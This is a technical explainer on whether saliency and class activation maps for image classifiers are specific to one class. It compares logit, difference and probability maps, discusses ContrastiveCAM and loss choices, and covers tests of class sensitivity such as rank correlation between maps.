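# Checking whether an explanation of an image classifier is specific to one class

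## What it means for an explanation to be specific to one class

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and gives a score to every name on a fixed list, such as "dog", "cat" or "airliner". Suppose it scores "dog" highest for a photograph of a dog sitting beside a cat. To find out why, an engineer can compute an attribution map (also called a saliency map), a heat map that gives each image location a number for how much it counted towards a chosen output. If the map for "dog" highlights both animals, the engineer can't tell from that map alone whether the cat's fur raised the score for "dog" or the method highlights whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the class chosen.

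In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. They first tried guided backpropagation, which traces a class score back to individual pixels and lets only positive signals through. Its maps for the two animals were nearly the same. Their own method, Grad-CAM, highlighted the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". They called its maps "class-discriminative", a term researchers now use for at least three different properties.

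### Features, scores and evidence

Most of these methods grew up around convolutional neural networks. The layers of such a network turn an image into feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid (14 by 14 cells in the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used) recording how strongly one visual pattern, say a pointed ear, appears in each part of the image. The classification head, meaning the last layer or layers, combines the features into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

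$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter.

Softmax suits a single-label classifier, which assigns one label to each image. Its probabilities sum to one, so raising only the cat's logit lowers the dog's probability. A multi-label classifier instead makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, usually by passing its logit through a sigmoid, so "dog" and "cat" can both score close to one. A cat in the picture then lowers the dog's score only if it lowers the dog's own logit.

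Evidence can therefore count for a class or against it. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured both kinds in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*. They replaced each small patch of an image with plausible alternatives from a generative model, and scored the patch as positive if the class was more probable with the original patch than without it. In one image, the network VGG19 had mislabelled an ox as a hartebeest, an African antelope. The face counted towards "ox" and the horns against it, because every hartebeest in the training photographs had horns, while some oxen had none. A map of only the positive evidence for "ox" would have shown the face but not explained the mistake.

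### Class activation mapping

For one family of networks, dividing a logit among image locations takes no approximation at all. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, considered networks that pool each feature map into a single number and feed those numbers to one linear layer. Write $h_{kp}$ for the activation of feature $k$ in cell $p$ of the grid, and $w_{ck}$ for the weight connecting feature $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the bias, a constant that Zhou and colleagues set to zero, the logit is

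$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\Big(\sum_p h_{kp}\Big) = \sum_p M_c(p), \qquad \text{where } M_c(p) = \sum_k w_{ck}\,h_{kp}.$$

Changing only the order of summation expresses the logit as an exact sum of contributions, one per cell. The grid of these contributions, $M_c$, is the class activation map, or CAM.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the photograph has two cells, one holding the dog and one the cat, and the network has three features: fur, long muzzle and slit pupils. Their activations, in that order, are 3, 4 and 0 in the dog's cell and 3, 0 and 3 in the cat's. The weights are 2, 2 and −1 for "dog" and 2, −1 and 2 for "cat".

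| Map | Dog's cell | Cat's cell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| "cat" | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| "dog" minus "cat" | 12 | −9 | 3 |

The map for "dog" correctly highlights the cat slightly, because fur raises the "dog" logit wherever it appears in the image. Subtracting the "cat" map cancels the fur's contribution and makes the value in the cat's cell negative. If these are the only two classes, softmax converts the "dog" logit's lead of 3 into a probability of about 95% for "dog".

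The sum is exact only for cells of the last feature grid. Each activation there depends on a whole region of the photograph, and software stretches the coarse grid to image size for display. A bright patch over the cat's ear therefore means that features computed in that area contributed, but not necessarily that the ear's pixels did.

### Grad-CAM and the other families

Many networks have a more complicated head, with no single weight linking a feature to a class. Grad-CAM puts an averaged gradient in the weight's place. Let $A^k$ be feature map $k$, $y^c$ the logit of class $c$ and $Z$ the number of cells:

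$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The derivative measures how fast the logit rises with the activation in one cell. Averaging over cells gives each feature map a single weight, and the ReLU sets negative totals in the weighted sum of the maps to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative locations probably belong to other categories, and they found that maps without it sometimes highlighted areas outside the target. The ReLU also removes evidence against the class, such as the ox's horns, but repeating the calculation with the sign of the gradient reversed recovers it.

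Averaging the gradients loses nothing for the pooled networks of Zhou and colleagues, because the gradient is the same in every cell. Grad-CAM then gives the CAM map again, up to scale and the ReLU. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proved this and showed that the guarantee fails for other heads. Suppose a feature has weight 3 on the left of the image and −1 on the right, so its average weight is 1. If the feature is active only on the right, it lowers the logit, yet Grad-CAM marks that side as support. The paper's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before summing over features. This restores the exact sum (apart from the bias) for any network ending in one fully connected layer.

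Pixel-gradient methods compute how the class score changes with each input pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the final score and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Masking methods hide part of the image and measure how much the output for the class changes. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches and have no convolutional feature maps to weight, so CAM-style methods for them use patch tokens or attention instead (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*).

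### Three claims under one name

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field has no consensus on what saliency maps are for. The varied uses of "class-discriminative" support this. Selvaraju and colleagues used the term to mean localising the target category in the image. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, apply it to maps that show why a model favours one class over a competing one. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, instead ask whether a method's map changes when the class changes but the image stays the same.

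Class sensitivity is how much the map changes with the target class. Localisation is the share of the map that falls on the target's object. Contrast is whether the map shows what favours the target over one or more rival classes. Any one of these properties can hold while the other two fail, although people tend to expect them together, and a good map for the dog-and-cat photograph might well have all three.

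Class sensitivity is the easiest property for an explanation to have. A program that draws new random noise for each class name produces completely different maps for "dog" and "cat", but those maps contain no information about either animal or the classifier.

Draelos and Carin note from earlier work that guided backpropagation tends to recover parts of the image itself. For a photograph of a single dog against a bare wall, its maps for "dog" and "cat" would therefore probably both trace the dog. A test of localisation alone, which only checks whether the "dog" map falls on the dog, would pass such a method even though its map hardly depended on the class.

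An explanation can correctly contrast two classes even if it misses the object and can look the same when the classes are swapped. Setpal and Liu trained a classifier on waterbirds photographed by water and landbirds photographed on land, then gave it a waterbird on land. It chose "landbird" with high confidence, largely because of the background. A correct map of what favoured "landbird" over "waterbird" therefore lies mostly on the land and misses the bird. Each number in the map is one class's contribution minus the other's, so swapping the classes flips every sign but leaves the sizes unchanged. Anyone who plots only the sizes will see the same picture twice and wrongly conclude that the map ignores the class.

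An explanation can also have two of the properties without showing why the network made its prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues altered their dog-and-cat photograph imperceptibly until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, which is fair for localisation, but neither map would help a user understand why the network predicted "airliner".

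Which property matters depends on the question. Elisha and colleagues call a map that answers "Why husky?" pointwise and one that answers "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" contrastive. Fur texture may distinguish the two breeds but not a dog from a cat.

### The snow leopard's face

The maps of two classes can overlap without any error in the calculation. In one photograph of a snow leopard that Yi and colleagues examined, VGG19's top two classes were "snow leopard" and "tiger", and the animal's face was positive evidence for both. By their measure, each class was more probable with the face in view than with plausible substitutes in its place. Since the probabilities sum to one, the gain came at the expense of the other classes. The face therefore favoured big cats over everything else, but this doesn't show how far it favoured one big cat over the other. In another of their photographs, a scuba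 diver above a coral reef, the diver supported "scuba diver" and counted against "coral reef", while the reef did the reverse. Both patterns are real, so a method that could only produce opposing evidence for two classes would misreport the snow leopard.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, found the same thing among dogs. They broke a network's internal features into recurring visual patterns and computed each pattern's effect on the logits of two breeds. For beagle and English foxhound, a pair the network often confuses, several important patterns raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled in the difference between the logits. For beagle and Rhodesian ridgeback, a pair it confuses less often, more of the patterns raised the beagle logit while barely affecting the ridgeback logit.

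The CAM maps for classes $a$ and $b$ differ in each cell $p$ by $\sum_k (w_{ak} - w_{bk})\,h_{kp}$. If the two sets of weights are nearly equal, the maps are too, even if each map faithfully accounts for its own class's logit. *Finer-CAM* (2025) reports that many pairs of classes have highly similar weights in the final layer, even in networks that accurately distinguish those classes.

Williamson and colleagues rightly note that a gradient reveals "support, but not necessarily specificity", but they also count near-identical maps for a network's top two classes as a failure of the method. That seems fair for an airplane and a barbell. For a tiger and a snow leopard, however, a faithful map of either logit should include the face. A user who wants to know why the network predicted one cat rather than the other needs a contrastive map.

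### Why there is no answer key

For real photographs, nobody has a correct map to compare an explanation with. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, call the correct map for such images "fundamentally ill-defined" because it depends on what the particular network learned, which is what the map is supposed to reveal. They imagine a tumour detector whose positive training X-rays all carry a small cross at the bottom. The detector learns the cross, so a map that marks the cross is correct, but a doctor who expects to see the tumour will reject it. A hand-drawn outline of the object records where a person would look, which may differ from what the network uses.

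Even full access to the network would not determine a unique map. In the table above, the maps for "dog" and for "dog" minus "cat" are both exact, but they differ in the sign of the cat's contribution. Masking part of the image and measuring the output doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on what replaces the masked part. When Yi and colleagues filled patches of a bird photograph with random Gaussian values, the probability of "ptarmigan" fell from 0.44 to 0.19 with the patch over the bird, and to 0.16 with the patch over the background. They attributed the larger drop to the unnatural look of the filled image, and it disappeared when a generative model filled the patch with realistic background instead.

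The remaining option is to test for consequences that a correct map should have, but plainly worthless maps can pass such tests. Average Drop, a popular score, measures how much confidence the classifier loses when everything outside the highlighted parts of an image is suppressed. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map that highlights every pixel equally gets the best possible score.

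## Choosing whether to explain one class score or the difference between two

A CAM map divides one class's logit among the cells of the feature grid, but a softmax classifier's prediction depends only on the differences between logits. Anyone making a map for "dog" therefore has to choose whether to explain the "dog" logit, its lead over the "cat" logit, or the probability that softmax computes from all the logits. In an image of both animals, this choice can move the map's brightest spot from one animal to the other.

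### A pattern that every class's map can share

Adding a constant $d$ to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax formula by $e^d$, which then cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c+d}}{\sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}+d}} = \frac{e^d\,e^{S_c}}{e^d\sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}} = P_c.$$

The same freedom carries over to maps, and it is easiest to see in HiResCAM, the method of Draelos and Carin. With $h_{kp}$ again standing for the activation of feature $k$ in cell $p$, its map for class $c$ is

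$$H_c(p) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h_{kp}}\,h_{kp}.$$

If the head is one linear layer without a bias, the cells of the map add up to the logit, $S_c = \sum_p H_c(p)$. Adding the same pattern $D(p)$, one number per cell, to the map of every class changes every logit by the same total, $d = \sum_p D(p)$, and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Setpal and Liu state as a theorem that HiResCAM maps that differ only by a pattern common to all classes correspond to the same prediction, however large the pattern is and wherever it lies.

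Suppose a classifier has only two classes, and a photograph has three regions: a dog, a cat and the background. The contributions below are invented. The third and fourth rows add 5 to the cat region for both classes.

| Map | Dog | Cat | Background | Sum (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| "cat" | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| "dog", with 5 added | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| "cat", with 5 added | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
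| "dog" minus "cat", before and after | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of "dog" is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, both before and after the addition. The "dog" map peaks on the dog before the addition and on the cat afterwards. An engineer who saw only the second map might conclude that the classifier had mistaken the cat for a dog. The difference map stays at 3, −2, 0.

A pattern shared by both classes can also remove the object from the map. Subtracting 5 from the dog region for both classes changes the "dog" map to −1, 1, 1. The ReLU step in Grad-CAM would then zero out the dog and leave the cat and the background, but the probability would still be 0.73. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, call this "sign collapse" because evidence for the class becomes evidence against it without changing the output.

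They also show how a network could come to have such a pattern. In a network that pools its feature maps, adding the same amount $\delta$ to the weights that connect one feature to all the classes adds $\delta$ times that feature's activations to every class's map. If the feature responds only to a cat's slit pupils, the result looks like the table above. The shared pattern is somewhat more constrained here than in the theorem, since it has to be a mixture of the network's own feature maps, and one set of weights determines it for all images.

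### Subtracting the rival's map

Setpal and Liu's remedy, ContrastiveCAM, subtracts the HiResCAM map of a rival class $r$ from that of the target:

$$C_{c,r}(p) = H_c(p) - H_r(p).$$

Any pattern common to both maps cancels. The difference maps also determine the probability, which a single class's map can't do:

$$P_c = \Big(\sum_r \exp\Big(-\sum_p C_{c,r}(p)\Big)\Big)^{-1}.$$

The outer sum includes the target itself, whose difference from itself is zero, so that term equals 1. In the example, the formula again gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$. The "dog" map's total of 6 is not enough on its own to work out this probability. If a cell is zero in the difference maps for every rival, its contributions have no effect on the probabilities. In the example, the background adds 1 to both logits, so it does not change the probabilities.

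With a thousand classes there are 999 difference maps for each target, too many to look at, so Setpal and Liu define an averaged version that subtracts the mean map of all the classes. This also cancels any shared pattern, but it compares the target with the average class, so a question about two particular classes still needs the pairwise map. Suppose a thousand-class network were given the dog-and-cat photograph, and no region contributed to the other 998 logits. The mean map would be at most 0.005 in any region, and subtracting it would leave the "dog" map at roughly 4, 1, 1. The cat would still appear as evidence for "dog". Averaging can also hide evidence. If a cell contributes 2 to the target, 1 to one rival and 3 to another, subtracting the mean of the three gives zero, although the cell helps the target against the first rival and hurts it against the second.

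Setpal and Liu call their maps unique, which is true only in the sense that adding the same pattern to every class's map doesn't change them. They can still change if a pattern that sums to zero is added to one class's map. For example, moving 3 units of the "dog" logit from the dog to the background would turn the difference map into 0, −2, 3 and leave both logits unchanged. For a given network, HiResCAM places the units by multiplying activations by gradients. The difference map depends on that rule, and subtracting one class's map from another's does nothing to justify it.

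A two-class network with a single output needs no subtraction, because the one logit it passes through a sigmoid already measures how far one class leads the other. A logit of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, the same as in the example. Setpal and Liu say that their method doesn't extend naturally to transformers, because attention mixes information between patches, so a patch's position in the last layer no longer indicates where the information came from.

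### What the gradient of a logit describes

Maps made from pixel gradients have the same weakness. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) considered adding an arbitrary function of the image, $g(x)$, to every logit. This leaves the predictions and the training loss the same for every image, but changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of $g$, which could look like any picture. They concluded that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

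This is puzzling because the gradient maps of ordinary networks usually do show something of the object. The paper's proposed explanation starts from a second way of interpreting a logit. Softmax exponentiates the logits and normalises them over classes. Normalising one class's exponentiated logit over all possible images instead would give a probability density, an estimate of how typical an image is of that class. The gradient of the "dog" logit would then indicate which pixel changes would make the picture a more typical dog photograph. The map looks sensible if the network has incidentally learned roughly what dog photographs look like.

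To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained a small residual network in several ways on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra penalty that pulled its implied density towards that of real images, and another had a penalty that pushed it away. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked least important with the average pixel value and measured how much accuracy fell. Maps from the first version did better than those from an ordinarily trained network, and maps from the second did worst. The second version was more accurate than the first, at 74.9% against 72.2%, so classification skill doesn't explain the order.

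Srinivas and Fleuret also tested how well each map identified pixels that the ordinary network could do without. Maps from the network with the improved density did this better than the ordinary network's own gradients. This counts against reading a logit gradient as a record of how that particular network decides, and Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using such maps for interpretation. Their experiments used small images and pixel gradients, so the advice may not apply to CAM-style maps of the last layer. They also warn that tests that delete pixels and track the logit measure the implied density too, so it is safer to track the change in probability or accuracy.

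### Training the head with a different loss

*How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on how much this matters in practice. The researchers first built two linear heads for the same network, which differed only in that one fixed vector was added to the weights of every class. The two heads give identical probabilities for every image. The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain the class "bighorn", a wild sheep, and scored the maps on a grid of photographs of different classes. The score is the share of a map's positive values that falls on the target's photograph. One head scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

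The usual training loss can't favour either head. It is the cross-entropy, $-\log P_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and it depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities. Binary cross-entropy instead treats every class as a separate yes-or-no decision, using the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$L = -\log\sigma(S_y) - \sum_{c\neq y}\log\big(1-\sigma(S_c)\big).$$

With binary cross-entropy, adding a constant to all the logits changes the loss. Suppose the photograph in the example carries only the label "dog". Adding 5 to both logits leaves the cross-entropy at 0.31 but raises the binary cross-entropy from about 5.0 to 10.0, because the network now gives "cat" an even higher probability. Adding the same vector to every class's weights avoids this penalty only if it changes no logit on any training image. If the features are varied enough, only the zero vector meets that condition.

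Gairola and colleagues compared the two losses on networks whose backbones (all the layers before the head) they had frozen, so that both heads received exactly the same features. The backbones were convolutional networks of the ResNet-50 type. One had learned from labelled images and three from images without labels, by the methods BYOL, MoCov2 and DINO. The fifth, CLIP, had learned from images paired with text. The grid scores of the LRP maps were:

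| Backbone's training | Cross-entropy head | Binary cross-entropy head |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 9% | 32% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

Replacing the last layer changed the explanations greatly, but it moved classification accuracy by less than one percentage point for the backbones trained with labels, BYOL, MoCov2 and DINO. The gap between the two losses for a given backbone was often as large as the gap between backbones, so anyone comparing the maps of two pretrained networks should first check how each network's last layer was trained.

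The gains were smaller for the vision transformers. For CGW1, a method that passes relevance back through the attention layers, binary cross-entropy raised the grid score by 15.7 points on a backbone trained with labels, 11.7 on DINO and 4.4 on MoCov3. For CausalX, which measures the effect of interventions on the prediction, the gains were 0.7, 5.3 and 3.8 points. B-cos transformers, whose layers make the network's computation easy to summarise as a map, had larger gains of between 20 and 33 points.

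A third method, Rollout, gained between 0.4 and 4.8 points, which is puzzling. As Gairola and colleagues describe it, Rollout only multiplies together the backbone's attention matrices, and when the backbone is frozen, these don't depend on the head. The choice of loss shouldn't affect its map, so the gains presumably have some other source.

On ordinary photographs, the score was the share of the map inside the box around the object. The transformers improved by at most 2.3 points, and a few scores fell slightly. A grid of unrelated pictures contains far more evidence for other classes than a typical photograph does, so results on grids probably overstate the improvement a user would notice.

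Grad-CAM and input-times-gradient, which multiplies each pixel by the gradient of the logit, did not improve consistently on conventional convolutional networks. Gairola and colleagues attribute this to two known weaknesses: pixel gradients in conventional networks are very noisy, and Grad-CAM tends to highlight the background in networks trained without labels. The second explanation fits their results on the backbone trained with labels, where Grad-CAM rose from 16% to 42% and even input-times-gradient rose from 10% to 18%. The problem seems to depend on the combination of method and backbone, so it is hard to predict from the method alone.

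### How arbitrary the maps of trained networks are

Gairola and colleagues hypothesize that shift-invariance explains the poor maps of heads trained with cross-entropy. Their hand-built pair of bighorn heads proves that such a shift is possible, but a short calculation suggests that ordinary training mostly doesn't produce one.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit as $P_c - t_c$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These slopes sum to $1 - 1 = 0$ over all classes, so each step of plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the classes' weight vectors in a linear head unchanged. The part common to all classes therefore keeps its random starting value, which is close to zero on average over a thousand classes, and weight decay (a routine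 penalty on large weights) shrinks it further.

Averaged over all the classes, the maps of an ordinary softmax network are close to zero everywhere, not a random pattern, so a plain map for "bighorn" is already roughly the averaged ContrastiveCAM. Zero on that map means "no better for bighorn than for the average class". A patch of mountain grass is therefore positive if it favours "bighorn" over the average of a thousand mostly unrelated classes, even if it favours "mountain goat" just as much. Under binary cross-entropy, a head that raised its "bighorn" logit for grass would be penalised on every goat photograph. This penalty would explain the better grid scores without any arbitrary shift. One could check by subtracting the average map from the maps of a head trained with softmax cross-entropy. If the calculation is right, the grid score should barely change.

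The freedom becomes a practical danger when someone trains a network to produce good-looking maps, because a penalty on the map can push the network towards using the shared pattern. In examples Setpal and Liu show from one such network, the HiResCAM maps lie on the object, but the difference maps show that the background decided the class.

To get better-anchored maps from an existing softmax network, Oh and Noh keep its head for predictions, train a second head on the same features with binary cross-entropy, and draw the maps from the second head. Their results are mixed. The Average Drop of CAM maps improved from 44.2% to 13.9% for a ResNet-50 on photographs of 200 bird species, but worsened from 31.5% to 43.6% for VGG-16 on car models. Even the improvements on Average Drop are weak evidence, because worthless maps can do well on it. When they used Grad-CAM to locate objects in ImageNet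 photographs, the share of images with both the right class and a good box rose from 37.0% to 44.7% for VGG-16 but fell from 41.1% to 40.3% for ResNet-50.

A more basic objection is that the map describes a head that did not make the prediction. If the two heads weigh a feature differently, the map will be wrong about the classifier in use, even if it outlines the bird neatly. This problem doesn't arise in Gairola and colleagues' experiments, because the map comes from the head that makes the prediction.

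### Explaining the probability

The probability is the third candidate, and many programs use it. Lerma and Lucas's formula for its gradient, rearranged slightly, shows that this choice amounts to a contrast. For any input or activation $x$,

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \sum_{r\neq c} P_r\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial S_r}{\partial x}\right).$$

Each rival class is weighted in proportion to its own probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for whole Grad-CAM maps before the ReLU: the map of the probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps. In the two-class example the weight is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.2, so HiResCAM applied to the probability gives roughly 0.6, −0.4, 0, a scaled copy of the difference map. With more classes, the formula automatically gives the most weight to the most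 probable rivals. If "dog" has a probability of 0.73, "cat" has 0.26 and the other 998 classes share 0.01, the cat receives 96% of the weight, compared with a thousandth in the averaged ContrastiveCAM.

*Score-CAM* (2019) compares logits with probabilities on a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The method masks the image with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting class score as that feature map's weight. The map for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals when the scores were logits but separated them when the scores were probabilities, even though the network assigned the cat a lower probability than the dog. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) likewise obtained contrastive maps from several methods, some of them on vision transformers, by starting the backward pass at the softmax output.

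The disadvantage appears when the classifier gives the class a probability close to 1. At 0.999, the weights in the formula add up to about 0.001, and the gradient nearly vanishes. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but for this reason they suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with logits. They recommend probabilities for methods such as Integrated Gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and so don't depend on a single gradient that may be tiny.

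*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite. CAM-style methods did better when they explained probabilities, and path methods did better with logits. Lerma and Lucas had argued mainly from the formulas, with a few preliminary trials, so the measured result deserves more weight, at least for CAM methods. A vanishing gradient might also do Grad-CAM little harm. With one dominant rival class, a small probability factor shrinks every cell of the map equally, and software rescales the map for display, so its shape stays the same unless the values get small enough for rounding errors to distort it.

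The same reasoning explains why the Grad-CAM maps hardly differed when Lerma and Lucas used the logarithm of the probability as the score. The gradient of $\log P_c$ is the gradient of $P_c$ divided by $P_c$, which is a single number for the whole image, so the maps must match after rescaling. In a path method, $P_c$ changes from image to image along the path, and there they did see a difference.

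### Which question each score answers

The classic argument for the logit comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. To generate the image most typical of a class for a given network, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to raise the class's score. They raised the logit because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. An image optimised for the probability of "dog" might show the absence of cats more than the presence of a dog. They tried the probability as well, and the pictures were less distinct. Their saliency maps for real photographs, among the first for deep networks, also use the logit.

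The three-region example illustrates this concern. Covering the cat with something that contributes nothing to either class lowers the "dog" logit from 6 to 5, because the cat's fur was weak evidence for a dog. But it lowers the "cat" logit from 5 to 2, so the probability of "dog" rises from 0.73 to 0.95. A map of the "dog" logit therefore marks the cat region as support for "dog", while a map of the probability marks it as evidence against, and both maps are accurate. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes the ambiguity in the opposite case, where covering a region lowers a class's probability. The region may have held evidence for that class, or covering it may have made another class more likely.

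A logit map therefore suits the question "which parts of this picture raise the dog score?", especially when an image can have several correct labels. In a multi-label classifier, each logit decides its own label and training with binary cross-entropy ties it to a fixed scale, so Srinivas and Fleuret's objection mostly does not apply. In a softmax classifier, the reader has to remember that the predictions do not fix the map's zero point.

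For "why dog and not cat?", the difference is the right score. Its sign determines which of the two classes ranks higher, and patterns shared by both classes don't affect the map. This also means that the map can't show what the two classes have in common. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* found that the logit maps of similar classes, such as breeds of dog, looked very similar, while their probability maps looked rather different. A difference map would leave the snow leopard's face blank to the extent that it supported "snow leopard" and "tiger" equally. This would mislead a zoologist who wants to know whether the network used the face at all.

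The probability is the natural choice when the user wants to know why the classifier is as confident as it is and has no particular rival class in mind. It is less suitable for comparing images, because the map's overall strength depends on the classifier's confidence.

When a map for "dog" highlights the cat, it helps to compute both the logit map and the difference map. In the example, the cat region has a value of 1 in the logit map and −2 in the difference map. A reader who saw only the 1 might think the method was faulty, and one who saw only the −2 might think the region counted only against "dog". Together, the values show that the network associates something in the region with dogs but associates the region more strongly with cats.

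## Checking that the map changes when the class changes

If a map for "dog" explains why the network preferred "dog" to "cat", the same method's map for "cat" should look different. The check needs only a second map of the same photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared such maps by eye in 2016 and found that those from several early methods looked much the same for every class. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues turned the comparison into a measure of class sensitivity in *There and Back Again* (2020). Sixt, Granz and Landgraf published a close variant, now known as Random Logit, at about the same time in *When Explanations Lie* (2019).

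### The procedure

1. Fix the image, the network's weights, the layer that supplies the features, and any smoothing of the map.
2. Draw one map for the predicted class and one for a second class.
3. Compute how similar the two maps are.
4. Repeat this for several hundred images, keeping one similarity value per image.
5. Compare the values with a reference level, such as the similarity of maps that can't depend on the class.

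Rebuffi and colleagues ran the test on the network VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. For each photograph, their second class was the one with the lowest score. For one photograph, the highest-scoring class was "Cardigan Welsh corgi" and the lowest was "black widow spider". They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank all locations in the same order of importance, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are reversed.

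Guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation) scored close to 1 at every layer. A contrastive version of excitation backpropagation came closest to 0. Grad-CAM and two other methods that add up signed contributions scored below 0.

A negative correlation is a sign that the map depends on the class. A corgi's fur may well count against "black widow spider", so a faithful map for the spider could be negative exactly where the corgi map is positive. Rebuffi and colleagues explain their negative scores similarly, saying the network has learned that the two classes oppose each other. They wanted values near 0 because they thought a map for a class absent from the photograph should be uninformative, but that target is doubtful if features of one class can count against another.

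For the same reason, it is better to keep the sign of the correlation. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses the absolute value, which treats a correlation of −1 as being as bad as a correlation of 1. Correct difference maps, which are exact opposites for the two classes, would get the worst possible score.

### Choosing the second class

The lowest-scoring class makes the test easy, because the network has usually learned to separate it sharply from the predicted class. The class with the second-highest score makes the test hard, because it may depend on much of the same evidence as the predicted class, but it is also the one a user is most likely to ask about. A random class usually falls in between, although ImageNet has so many dog breeds that a random class chosen for a dog image is sometimes another breed.

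Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, used both a runner-up and a random class, which shows how much the choice matters. They explained a video classifier that recognises ways of handling objects. Two of their methods were Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and MambaLRP, a version of relevance propagation for networks that process a video as one long sequence. The third was their own method, READ, which traces the classifier's final internal state back to parts of the video. The correlations between the maps for the predicted class and the second class, on one dataset and one size of network, were:

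| Method | Runner-up class | Random class |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| MambaLRP | 0.70 | −0.09 |
| READ | 0.45 | −0.03 |

Switching to a random class changes MambaLRP's maps completely but barely changes Layer-CAM's, whose correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.77 on all three datasets and all three network sizes. Testing only the runner-up class would miss this difference, because the two methods look equally bad on that test. MambaLRP's correlation of 0.70 with the runner-up probably comes from shared evidence, since the two most likely actions in a clip often involve the same hands and the same object.

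The choice of classes may also explain why studies disagree about Grad-CAM. Its maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes were negatively correlated on VGG16, but Williamson and colleagues found heavy overlap between its maps for the top two classes on the closely related VGG-19. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods on a single image and judged that most of them, except Grad-CAM, were not class-sensitive. One image is too few to rank methods, and a verdict on a method is hard to interpret without knowing which classes were compared.

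### Choosing the similarity measure

If a map has $n$ locations with no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of location $i$ in the two maps, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Top-$k$ overlap compares only the $k$ highest-valued locations in each map. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are these two sets of locations, the overlap is $|T_a \cap T_b|/k$.

The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose a map has 20 cells, so the top 5% is a single cell. If the second map swaps the two highest cells and leaves the rest alone, the overlap is 0% but the correlation is 0.998. If the second map keeps the highest cell and reverses the order of the other 19, the overlap is 100% and the correlation is −0.71.

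This matters because CAM-style maps are coarse. The last feature grid of a ResNet-50 normally has 7 by 7 cells, so the top 5% of the enlarged map covers only two or three cells, and a small shift of the peak can change the overlap a lot. The correlation is steadier, but it gives the order of unimportant background cells as much weight as the order of the important ones. Reporting both measures takes little extra work.

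Neither measure reflects a map's overall strength. If the map for "cat" is the map for "dog" divided by ten, the two are identical by both measures, although each region contributes ten times as much to "dog". Many methods also set negative values to zero, which can leave a blank map for a class with little support. Blank maps should be counted separately, because the "top 5%" of a blank map depends on how the software breaks ties.

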